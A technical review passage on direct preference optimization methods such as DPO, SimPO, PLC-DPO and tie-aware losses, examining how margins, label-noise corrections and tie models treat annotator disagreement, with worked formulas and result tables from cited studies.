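Over-optimization, in which training keeps improving its own measure of success while the real results get worse, can occur without a margin like SimPO's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO, IPO and SLiC at three model sizes, and DPO has no added margin. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) traces a related problem to any loss that specifies only the difference between two answers, so "margin-based" in its title covers plain DPO too. Under such a loss, even the rejected answer can become more likely as the difference grows, provided the chosen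 one gains more.

The missing reference model is another possible cause. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive SimPO's basic form by replacing the usual penalty for straying from the reference model with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many answers. The formula for the best policy stays the same except that the reference model's probability drops out. The derivation doesn't produce the length division or the margin. They treat both as practical additions, with γ as a fixed substitute for DPO's margin, which varies by pair.

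Çağatan and Akgün then tried the entropy bonus in online training, where the policy writes new answers and a reward model scores them. Models of all three sizes over-optimized at a learning rate that worked well with the usual penalty. They suspect that SimPO is more stable because its fixed dataset and its margin partly replace the reference model. The dataset plausibly helps, but it's less obvious that the margin does, since it keeps the push on a pair strong for longer, and they didn't test it separately.

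*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) takes the opposite view of the margin, arguing that SimPO produces confident falsehoods because it keeps widening the gap after the chosen answer has overtaken the rejected one, whether or not the chosen answer is factually grounded. The plain logistic loss also keeps widening the gap, though less strongly. And confidence about facts is a separate issue from whether the gap matches a split vote among annotators.

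No published study seems to vary a fixed margin and compare the resulting gaps with human vote shares. The closest is *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024), which trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with the hinge loss, DPO and IPO, at six regularization settings each. Wider gaps between the likelihoods of the better and worse answers didn't reliably improve results, and very wide ones made them worse, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. Slightly lower likelihoods for the better answers tended to go with more varied output and better performance on new prompts.

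Shi and colleagues' result supports only a guess about SimPO, because they kept the hinge margin at 1 throughout and scored the answers with a reward model. In SimPO, a larger margin also lowered the likelihood of chosen answers, so a moderate margin might leave a model's answers no less varied, or even more varied. A direct test would be to train the same model on MultiPref with several values of γ and compare its gaps on held-out pairs with the four votes on each, which would take fairly little compute.

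### The margin as a ratio

A fixed γ is hard to choose because its effect depends on β and on the data. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SimPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on pairs with small initial gaps and on pairs with large ones. With small gaps, the win rate was 49.5% at γ = 1, 46.9% at γ = 3 and 3.2% at γ = 6. With large gaps, it stayed between 30% and 31.5%. They conclude that data with small gaps need a small margin.

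That may well be true, but the comparison exaggerates it, because β was 2 for the first kind of data and 10 for the second. With γ = 6, the chosen answer's tokens had to be about 20 times as probable as the rejected one's in the first case, but only 1.8 times as probable in the second. A margin as large as the first might ruin a model trained on any data.

Their own method removes β. With a_w and a_l for the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, the gap becomes a ratio:

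m = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

The gap m always lies between −1 and 1. Training minimizes the squared distance between m and a target ξ, but hardly penalizes gaps that already exceed the target. Without this exception, the win rate on one Llama dataset fell from 57.5 to 21.7. Fan and colleagues set ξ from the untrained policy's gaps instead of searching for it by trial and error. They use the 95th percentile of those gaps for pairs selected by a strong reward model, which tend to have small gaps, and the 99.9th for pairs selected by a weaker one. Across four datasets, their method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's.

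If a pair came with all its votes, this loss would respect them. Ignoring the slight penalty above the target, the average loss is smallest at

m = (2p − 1) ξ

so a six-to-four vote gets a fifth of the full target, as under IPO. But all four datasets have a single label per pair, which a reward model assigned, and training then pulls every pair towards the whole of ξ. Since ξ is the 95th percentile or higher, at least 95% of pairs start below it, including any on which people would have split evenly. Fan and colleagues leave a separate target for each pair to future work.

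## Methods that shrink or drop the margin on unclear pairs

Fan and colleagues left open how to give each pair its own target. Several other groups have tried, mostly by lowering the margin on pairs that look unclear, and some also drop or reverse labels. Each method needs a signal for which pairs are unclear, which can be the model's own reward gap, the annotators' strength ratings, or the agreement among several annotators.

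Even with a perfect signal, shrinking the margin can only restore the plain logistic loss, which still has no finite optimum when a pair has a single label. Preserving the split therefore requires more than removing the margin.

### Margins that follow the model's own gap

In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed margin with a separate one for each pair. Their method, γ-PO, works on top of DPO or SimPO. In every batch, it sets the margins to minimize the loss, with a penalty for making them very unequal. Lowering a margin reduces the loss most where the gap is small, so unclear pairs end up with margins below the starting value and pairs with wide gaps end up with margins above it. Qin and colleagues instead gave unclear pairs larger margins than clear ones.

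Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.3 to 31.2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 54.3 to 55.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sun and colleagues also swapped some of the labels at random. γ-PO's average lead over SimPO across three win rates was 2.1 points on the original Mistral data, 1.4 points with 10% of labels swapped and 1.6 points with 20%. The lead was largest on the original data, but it should have grown with the number of bad labels if the gain came mainly from discounting doubtful ones.

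Sun and colleagues argue that their margins act like soft labels that become softer on unclear pairs. Their proof shows that the two losses match in value, but not that the same reward gap minimizes both. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, whereas with a single label and a smaller margin, it keeps falling as the gap grows. The proof also assumes that the change in the margin is much smaller than the gap, which fails when the gap is near zero.

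Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, object that SimPO's single margin ignores how much pairs differ. Their margin is

γ + αz

where z is the pair's DPO gap after subtracting the average gap and dividing by the standard deviation. With γ = 1 and α = 0.2, a pair two standard deviations below average gets a margin of 0.6, and one two above gets 1.4. Setting α to zero gives back SimPO. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

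Both methods treat a small gap as a sign that a pair is unclear. But the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave contested pairs gaps about as wide as those of agreed pairs. If a policy's implicit rewards behave similarly, the necklace pair gets a full margin or a larger one. The rule also gives pairs with wider gaps larger margins, which widen those gaps further.

### Three losses in place of one margin

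*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) drops the margin and instead determines, at every training step, how much to rely on each pair's label.

1. It computes the DPO gap h, subtracts a running average of recent gaps and divides by their running standard deviation. The result is z.
2. It turns z into three weights that add up to 1. The "clean" weight grows as z rises and the "flipped" weight grows as z falls. The "tie" weight is largest when z is near zero.
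3. It applies a separate loss for each state, in proportion to the weights. The clean loss, −log σ(h), favours the recorded winner. The flipped loss, −log σ(−h), favours the recorded loser. The tie loss, log(1 + e^|h|), pulls the gap towards zero.
4. It blends this mixture with plain DPO. The mixture counts for more when one state clearly dominates, and for nothing when all three weights are equal. The first 7% of training uses DPO alone.

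Training treats the weights as fixed within each step, so the policy can't lower its loss by reclassifying a pair.

Cho and colleagues compared six methods across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, with a reward model as the judge. PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons against DPO on average. rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed share of wrong labels, came second at 55.5%, and γ-PO was about level with DPO at 49.7%. PLC-DPO's win rate varied widely by dataset, averaging 74.3% on one and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, but only 50.6% and 50.2% on the other two.

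Awkwardly, the subtraction in step 1 makes doubt greatest at the average gap rather than at a gap of zero. Suppose that gaps average 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and that the three states start out equally likely. The settings from the main experiments then give the following weights.

| Gap h | z | Clean | Flipped | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
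| 0 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.06 |

A pair counts as flipped if the policy scores its two responses exactly equally. The pair with z = 0 gets the largest tie weight, but its three weights are equal, so step 4 reverts it to plain DPO. A starting weight that favours clean labels would reduce the effect but not remove it.

### How well the tie weight finds ties

To test the tie state, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two answers had equal scores, and chose the "winner" of each at random. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 points without such pairs to 18.5 points at 30%. At 30%, PLC-DPO's win rate was 68.5%, against 51.6% for RE-PO, which can treat a label as correct or reversed but has no tie state.

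The tie weight seems to contribute little to this. When a model trained on the unaltered data scored the 30% set, the average tie weight was 0.094 on the equal-score pairs and 0.084 on the rest, with an AUROC of 0.619. The clean weight on the equal-score pairs was 0.711, even though their labels were random. In a separate test on a smaller model, removing the tie state lowered the average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

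Cho and colleagues also scored MultiPref, whose four votes per pair give the only check against human disagreement.

| Annotators' votes | Pairs | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divergent | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The average weight on the tie loss is higher for divergent pairs (0.090) than for unanimous ones (0.081), as it should be, and with this many pairs the difference can't be due to chance. This improves on ordinary reward models, whose gaps pointed slightly the wrong way. But the difference would hardly affect training. The three-part mixture made up about 29% of the loss on average over a full run, so the tie loss would account for about 2.6% of the loss on a divergent pair and 2.3% on a unanimous one. The averages also don't show how well the weight separates individual pairs. On the equal-score test, a difference of similar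 size went with an AUROC of only 0.619.

A tie weight also cannot distinguish indifference from opposition, because it depends only on how close z is to zero. "Divergent" here covers any pair with a dissenting minority, even if the dissent is mild, so it is broader than Zhang and colleagues' category of diverging pairs.

### When a dissenting vote looks like a mistake

The flipped state is riskier for legitimate disagreement. In the earlier example, ten similar necklace questions have one label each, six for the long answer and four for the short one. Once the policy leans towards the long answer, the four labels for the short one have negative gaps. PLC-DPO may then treat those labels as flipped and train on their opposites. In the extreme case, it trains as if all ten people had chosen the long answer. Plain DPO would have averaged the ten labels and settled at the calibrated gap.

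Cho and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the policy's early errors could be self-reinforcing. They cite the frozen reference model, the delayed start and the caution in step 4 as safeguards. The first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction. When 20% of labels were swapped at random, the flipped weight identified the swapped pairs with an AUROC of 0.731. Extending the DPO-only phase from 7% to 30% of training barely changed the AUROC (0.734). On unaltered data, the flipped weight also predicted where a separate reward model disagreed with the label (AUROC 0.779).

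This is decent evidence that early errors don't become permanent. It doesn't show that the reversed labels were wrong, because a reward model that reflects the majority's taste will also contradict a minority label, and most of the win rates here came from the same reward model. Detection was much worse when the swapped labels were on hard pairs. With 5% swapped, the swapped pairs had an average flipped weight of 0.074 and the untouched pairs 0.275, although the swapped pairs should have had the higher weight. With 30% swapped, the AUROC was 0.592.

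Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that part of this problem has no solution. Suppose someone knows the true preference on a pair exactly, sees one label, and must say whether an error has reversed it. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|h|)

If honest votes on a pair would split six to four, a minority label is more likely to be an error than an honest vote only when random errors reverse more than 40% of labels, which is close to the 50% error rate of a coin toss. Errors are usually rarer than that, so distrusting the minority is even harder to justify. If errors reverse one label in ten, a minority label on this pair has an 86% chance of being an honest vote. On a nine-to-one pair, the chance is 50%.

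Luo and colleagues also show that finding every reversed label among n pairs requires true gaps of about log n. For the 19,852 pairs in their experiment, that is a gap of 9.9, or 99.995% agreement on every pair. Agreement is far lower when people differ about length or tone.

Their own method, RW-DPO, gives each label a reliability between 0 and 1, where 1 means full trust, 0.5 makes the label uninformative and 0 reverses it. A label keeps a reliability of exactly 1 if the model agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly. They don't subtract the average gap, so a negative score always means that the model prefers the other answer. They compared RW-DPO with PLC-DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using PLC-DPO's published recipe. The win rates are against DPO trained on the original labels, and the last two columns give the share of each method's total correction that fell on swapped labels.

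| Labels swapped | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO, on target | RW-DPO, on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5 | 54.0 | 55.1 | 30% | 51% |

PLC-DPO's corrections fell on swapped labels no more often than chance, yet its win rate held up, so the method doesn't work by finding the wrong labels. Ordinary label smoothing, which trains every pair on the same soft label, did worse than DPO in this experiment, which is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation that general softening helps.

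RW-DPO suppresses dissent less because in these runs it only weakened labels and never reversed them. A dissenting vote keeps its full weight while the model's lead for the other answer is small. Once the lead passes the cutoff, though, a modest drop in the vote's assigned reliability has a large effect. If the reliability of the four dissenting votes on a six-to-four pair drops to 0.75, the implied share for the majority's answer rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

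### Strength ratings and a scale for each prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, return to strength ratings. Like Meta, they give stronger preferences a larger margin γ. They add a learned scale c for each prompt, meant to be large where preferences are noisy, and they test two ways of combining it with the margin:

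margin inside the division: −log σ((h − γ) / c)

margin outside the division: −log σ(h/c − γ)

With the margin outside, the chosen answer must lead by cγ, so a noisier prompt requires a larger lead. With the margin inside, the required lead stays at γ, but the push at that point weakens from 0.5 to 0.5/c. For example, if γ is 1 and c is 2, the required lead is 2 with the margin outside. With the margin inside, it is still 1, but the push there is halved to 0.25.

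When the loss counts all the votes, even the inside version, which seems better suited to contested pairs, widens the gap on a noisy prompt. For a six-to-four vote with γ = 1, the optimal gap rises from 0.73 at c = 1 to 1.07 at c = 2 with the margin inside, and to 1.46 with it outside. Without any margin, it would still double, from 0.41 to 0.81. The formula assumes that noise hides part of people's real preference, so it treats a 60% share on a noisy prompt as a sign of a larger difference in quality than the same share on a clear prompt. That makes sense if the noise comes from annotators' mistakes, but if people want different things, the larger gap overstates what they agree on.

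To learn the scale c, Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups. Each policy then scores the group it hasn't seen. The fit pushes c up where the policy's gap falls short of the margin and down where the gap exceeds it. A small network learns to predict c, limited to between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt.

The inside version with gaps averaged per token, as in SimPO, gave the strongest results. The next table shows win rates against DPO for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer2, as judged by a reward model.

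| Method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Graded margin, no prompt scale | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Margin outside | 54.5 | 53.3 |
| Margin inside | 59.4 | 55.8 |
| Margin inside, per token, c fixed at 1 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Margin inside, per token, learned c | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| SimPO | 61.0 | 58.9 |

The learned scale adds six to nine points in the per-token version but at most about one in the ordinary version. These results all come from a single training seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

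Khorasani and colleagues warn that c may not measure annotators' uncertainty. It may instead reflect a difficult task, an unclear prompt or flaws in the auxiliary policies. They prove that differences in answer length alone can give two prompts different scales, even when their margins and per-token gaps are identical. The method also provides no way to check c against individual votes, because it uses one combined rating per comparison and drops ties.

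They separately checked whether preference strength predicts agreement. When an annotator's colleagues all preferred the same answer, the annotator agreed with them 96% of the time if their preferences were weak and 100% of the time if they were stronger. This supports using the ratings. But the colleagues agreed with each other in nearly all the votes examined, so the data contain few contested pairs, and the win rates can't show how the method treats those pairs.

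### Selecting by agreement

Agreement among several annotators is the most direct signal and the most expensive to collect. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) use it to train a model to detect sexism in social media posts, each labeled by six annotators. Each post becomes a preference pair, with the majority's label as the chosen answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. They ranked 5,536 pairs mainly by agreement and trained GPT-4o with DPO on various subsets. Before training, GPT-4o's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances the two classes, was 0.724.

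| Training pairs | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |
| Top 30%, all unanimous | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Top 50% | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Random 50% | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| Three-to-three splits only | 665 | 0.653 |

Dropping contested posts neither hurt nor helped, since random subsets of the same size did as well in all five comparisons. With only 554 pairs, a small Llama model did worse when trained on unanimous posts (0.512) than on a random sample (0.543). Training only on evenly split posts clearly hurt performance, which is unsurprising because a three-to-three vote has no majority, so the "chosen" label is arbitrary.

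The method also includes a rule for when the finished model should pass a post to a person instead of answering. The rule uses a score that combines the model's confidence, the annotators' agreement and a measure of uncertainty about individual words. Answering only the more certain half of the posts raised accuracy from 82.8% to 96.2%. But a deployed system has no annotator votes on a new post, so it has to predict agreement from the text. With predicted agreement, that accuracy was 88.7%, only slightly above the 87.9% for confidence alone. For two smaller open models, confidence alone worked better than the combined score.

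When annotators split, abstaining is fairer than giving a confident label, because a person then decides the case. But the model abstained unevenly. At half coverage, it declined 59–66% of the posts in each category of sexism and none of the 143 posts without a category. Accuracy is also measured as agreement with the majority, so leaving out disputed posts is bound to raise it somewhat.

### Imitation in place of comparison

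Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, keep the unclear pairs but change what the model learns from them. They define the margin as the difference between the ratings that language models gave the two answers, so a small margin means a near-tie in AI ratings rather than a disagreement among people. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on sets of 5,000 pairs, results got worse as the margins shrank. They suspect that very similar answers make the gradients unstable, which can make even the chosen answer less likely.

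They therefore use DPO only on the clearer pairs, then train the model to imitate the chosen answer in the rest, about a tenth of the data. This method had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4 for DPO, and also beat discarding the unclear pairs. On Arena-Hard, however, it scored 16.6 against DPO's 20.4. The benefit also disappears if too many pairs count as unclear. With half the data assigned to imitation, the AlpacaEval figure was 3.8, about where the model started.

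For near-ties, imitation has an advantage over any loss on the gap because it never directly trains the model against the rejected answer. If ten similar necklace questions each came with one person's choice, a model that imitated the choices perfectly would write long answers 60% of the time and short ones 40%. But Pang and colleagues' rule would count the necklace pair as clear and send it to DPO if the AI judge rated the long answer much higher.

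### What filtering does to minority views

Down-weighting can mean lowering the weight of a whole pair or only of the votes that contradict the model's prediction. The two approaches give very different results for a six-to-four vote under the plain logistic loss.

| Treatment | Optimal gap | Implied share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten votes | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Halve the weight of all ten | 0.41 | 0.60 |
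| Halve the weight of the four dissenting votes | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Drop or reverse the four dissenting votes | no finite value | 1.00 |

Halving a pair's weight in the loss keeps the balance between its votes and only reduces the pair's influence on the shared parameters. A method that relies on the gap between the model's scores for the two responses tends to weaken only the dissenting votes, because those labels conflict with the model's ranking.

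Dropping a pair favours neither side directly, but it doesn't leave the model neutral, because the score gap on that pair then depends on what the model learned elsewhere. Suppose annotators unanimously preferred the longer answer in many other pairs because the shorter one left out something essential. A model trained only on those pairs may learn to favour length and score the long necklace answer well above the short one, even though its training data included no votes on the necklace question.

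The loss also affects some annotators more than others. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that majority votes can marginalize minority views, and keeping only unanimous pairs has a similar effect. If an annotator sides with the majority on most questions but regularly dissents on one kind of post, the filter removes all of those dissenting votes, and in the remaining data that annotator agrees with everyone else.

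## Letting annotators and models say that two answers are equal

Most of these methods use scores to estimate which pairs are unclear. Annotators could mark those pairs themselves if the form allowed ties and the training loss assigned ties a probability. Statisticians found two ways to assign that probability more than fifty years ago, and the margin loss is part of the first.

### The margin as a tie model without ties

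With equal scores and a margin of 1, the two answers' chances of winning add up to only 0.54. In a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, the remainder is the chance of a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind it. A judge whose perception isn't sharp enough can't choose between two similar items, so judges name a winner only when the difference passes a threshold. Let γ be that threshold, W the share of annotators who prefer the first answer, L the share who prefer the second, and T the share who call a tie. Then

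W = σ(h − γ)

L = σ(−h − γ)

T = 1 − W − L = (e^(2γ) − 1) × W × L

The negative logarithm of W is the logistic loss with margin γ. As Chen and colleagues point out, DPO with a fixed margin is therefore the Rao-Kupper model fitted to the wins and losses, with the ties left out. On this reading, the size of the margin implies how often people can't choose between two answers. When the scores are equal, the probability of a tie, T, is 0.24 for γ = 0.5 and 0.64 for γ = 1.5, the two ends of the range recommended for SimPO.

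Leaving the ties out biases the result. Suppose the model is right and training has reached the true gap, so the loss should now leave it alone. A vote for the first answer pushes the gap up with strength 1 − W, and a vote for the second pushes it down with strength 1 − L. Since these votes occur in shares W and L, the net push is

W(1 − W) − L(1 − L) = (W − L)(1 − W − L) = (W − L) × T

This is positive whenever the first answer leads and some annotators would have called a tie, so the gap keeps growing past its true value. Each tie label pulls the gap towards zero with strength W − L, and a share T of the labels are ties. Putting the ties back into the data exactly cancels the outward push.

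Training on ties doesn't require a new loss, because −log T is, apart from a constant, the sum of two margin losses, one with each answer as the winner. A developer who already trains with a fixed margin could therefore keep the tied pairs and enter each one twice, once in each order. Entering each pair once with a random winner removes only half of the outward push. Either way, the correction assumes that γ matches the rate at which people call ties.

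Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement, that W/L should equal e^h however many ties there are. It makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of W and L:

W = 1 / (1 + e^(−h) + 2ν e^(−h/2))

T = 2ν e^(−h/2) × W

Here ν sets how common ties are. If Davidson's model is right, a developer can drop the ties and still recover the true gap with the plain logistic loss. Adding a margin to that loss would distort the estimate.

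### When annotators have to pick a winner

Many forms don't offer a tie, so indifferent annotators have to pick an answer. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that the Rao-Kupper model holds and that these annotators choose at random. They prove that a reward model trained with the plain loss then learns too small a reward gap between the two answers, even with unlimited data, because the ties add equally to both sides of the vote. The shortfall is never more than log((1 + e^(2γ)) / (2e^γ)), which is 0.43 when the threshold γ is 1.

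The table compares this case with the others. It assumes a threshold of 1, unlimited votes and the Rao-Kupper model.

| Treatment of ties | Training loss | Learned gap if the true gap is 0.5 | Learned gap if the true gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as ties | Rao-Kupper | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Annotators pick at random | plain logistic | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Annotators pick at random | margin of 1 | 0.71 | 1.36 |
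| Dropped | plain logistic | 0.73 | 1.43 |
| Dropped | margin of 1 | 1.25 | 2.21 |

The second row justifies margins better than the analogy with classifiers does. If forced choices hide indifference, the learned gaps are too small and need widening. Liu and colleagues propose a correction that works like a margin but grows with the current gap, from zero when the two scores are equal up to the limit of 0.43. The third row shows that a fixed margin of 1 widens the gaps too much.

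The case for widening the gap depends on the assumption that some annotators had no preference and chose at random. If a six-to-four vote includes such choices, the preference among the other annotators is stronger than six to four. If all ten annotators meant what they chose, the correction exaggerates the majority's lead. Liu and colleagues had no human tie labels to test this, so they asked open language models to label ties in an existing dataset. On that data, the tie model consistently trained better policies than Bradley-Terry.

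### Tied pairs in DPO

Chen and colleagues built both tie models into DPO and called the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. They assumed that people call a tie on half of all evenly matched pairs, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.10 in DPO-RK and ν = 1 in DPO-D.

They tested both of them on translation and summarization. For translation, a seven-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored them against a human translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as tied. About 15% of the summary pairs counted as ties.

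Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better answer as the winner, worsened results on all three test sets at nearly every distance from the reference model. This supports the usual practice of discarding tied pairs. DPO-RK and DPO-D used the same pairs, labeled as ties, without this loss of quality. Their best translations and summaries were about as good as those from DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the models stayed closer to the reference model.

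The reward gaps on new translation pairs are more relevant to disagreement. The table gives their averages and standard deviations at β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

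DPO trained only on clear pairs gave nearly every tied pair a preference probability close to 0 or 1. The average gap on tied pairs was close to zero only because large gaps in opposite directions canceled out. This version of DPO had no margin, so leaving near-ties out of the training data is enough to make a policy strongly prefer one answer in such pairs. Including near-ties shrank the gaps even in ordinary DPO, because the "winner" of a near-tie is almost arbitrary and the labels average out. The tie-aware losses shrank the gaps further and made clear and tied pairs easier to tell apart. When new pairs were classified as clear or tied using the Rao-Kupper formula, DPO-RK recognized 72% of the ties, compared with 33% for DPO trained on clear pairs.

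However, no person had called any of these pairs a tie. Two translations with the same BLEURT score may still differ in ways that readers care about.

### How much of TODO's gain comes from the ties

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, arrived at the same loss as DPO-RK, with γ = 0.5. They trained two models on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and varied the share of ties from 0 to 30%, counting a pair as a tie when an AI had given both answers the same quality score. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo grades conversations out of 10, the Mistral model scored as follows.

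| Share of ties | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 |

TODO leads throughout, but its lead is largest when the data contain no ties. Without ties, TODO is just DPO with a fixed margin of 0.5, so the tie model can't explain that gain. The pattern is the same in this model's averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning, where TODO led by 4.8 points without ties and by 0.4 points with 20% ties. Both methods' MT-Bench scores fell as ties replaced clear pairs in a dataset of fixed size. The Llama model, however, gained from ties, with its best MT-Bench result (6.91, against 6.73 for DPO) at a 20% share.

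Conversations from Chatbot Arena, where human users can declare a tie, are a better test. When the training data included 17% ties, TODO's accuracy on test pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. The tie labels seem to have helped TODO here, though the differences are only one or two percentage points.

### Tie training

Tied pairs can be useful even without a new loss. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes tie training, which uses such pairs to stop models from relying on superficial features. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is much longer. If the training data contain this pair with each answer as the winner half the time, the plain logistic loss is lowest at a gap of zero. The model can reach that gap only by giving length less weight.

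Their theory divides an answer's features into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which only correlate with quality in the training data. They model the score as a weighted sum of both and assume that reward gaps stay small. A spurious feature such as length can then gain weight because chosen answers are longer on average, or because length correlates with something people value, such as completeness. According to their theorem, if either is true, the best-fitting model "generically" gives spurious features some weight, however much data there is.

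The word "generically" excludes an important case. If votes follow the Bradley-Terry model with a score that ignores length, the two effects cancel, and with unlimited votes the plain loss gives length a weight of zero. The effects can fail to cancel when each label records only the better answer, because the data then no longer reflect how close the comparison was. The theorem is therefore a further reason to worry about reducing votes to a winner, more than a criticism of DPO itself.

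A second theorem shows that, under further assumptions, ties shrink the spurious weights without changing the causal ones. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) describes an experiment in which a one-billion-parameter Llama model had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance determined which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size had a 0.99 correlation with the hotel's true value. The researchers then tested the model with the correlation intact, removed and reversed.

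| Training data | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, similar irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, very different irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The gain probably didn't come simply from the ties adding more data. In a related test on a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the number of clear pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000. With ties making up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%.

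Some ties help much more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, that a tie corrects the model in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is the model's current gap on the pair. A tie that the model already scores as equal changes nothing, and a badly chosen one can increase the model's reliance on spurious features. Picking the ties with the widest gaps reduced this reliance about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties, and it doesn't require knowing which features are spurious. By the earlier formulas, a margin in the loss would weaken the correction from ties. Near a gap of zero, a margin of 1 weakens the pull of a balanced tie by about a fifth, and a margin of 3 by about four fifths.

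Tie training still requires someone to find equally good answers, and a judge biased towards long answers will pick the wrong ones. It also assumes that changing a spurious feature wouldn't change anyone's preference. That assumption fails for length in the necklace question, because length is what the annotators disagree about. If a developer treats length as spurious and trains on ties that differ in it, the model learns to ignore length. That gives an evenly split pair the right gap, but it also erases a real six-to-four preference for the longer answer.

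### Testing reward models on equally correct answers

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and there is no good reason for a reward model to score "red" above "green". The ties portion of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public test of reward models, consists of 102 such prompts. A model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one. It gets more credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones.

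In the comparison published with the benchmark, the 21 leading models scored from 67.2 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 90.6 (a version of LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter judge) on ties. Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7. Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter model, had the best overall average but scored 81.2 on ties, below LMUnit. A model that is good at picking the best answer therefore won't necessarily give similar scores to equally good ones.

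Some researchers skip the benchmark's ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, omits them because it evaluates AI judges by having them choose the best of four answers, and ties don't fit that format.

A model can also pass the test despite having an arbitrary preference between correct answers. It passes if it scores "red" 3 points above "green" and every wrong answer at least 4 points below both, although a gap of 3 implies that 95% of people prefer "red". Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't change the result. The benchmark can therefore detect a model that ranks some correct answers almost as low as wrong ones, but it can't detect whether a margin has stretched all the gaps evenly.

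### A split population may contain no ties

A tie label records that one person is indifferent. If six annotators firmly prefer the long answer about necklaces and four firmly prefer the short one, none of them calls a tie, even on a well-designed form. The data for the tie-aware losses then contain only pairs with a winner, and DPO-RK reduces to the margin loss. With Chen and colleagues' settings, the best gap for this vote is 0.78 in DPO-RK and 0.81 in DPO-D, about twice the calibrated 0.41. For an evenly split vote, both give the correct gap of zero, but they also predict that half of the annotators will call a tie when none did. PLC-DPO's tie state also misses disagreement between annotators with firm preferences.

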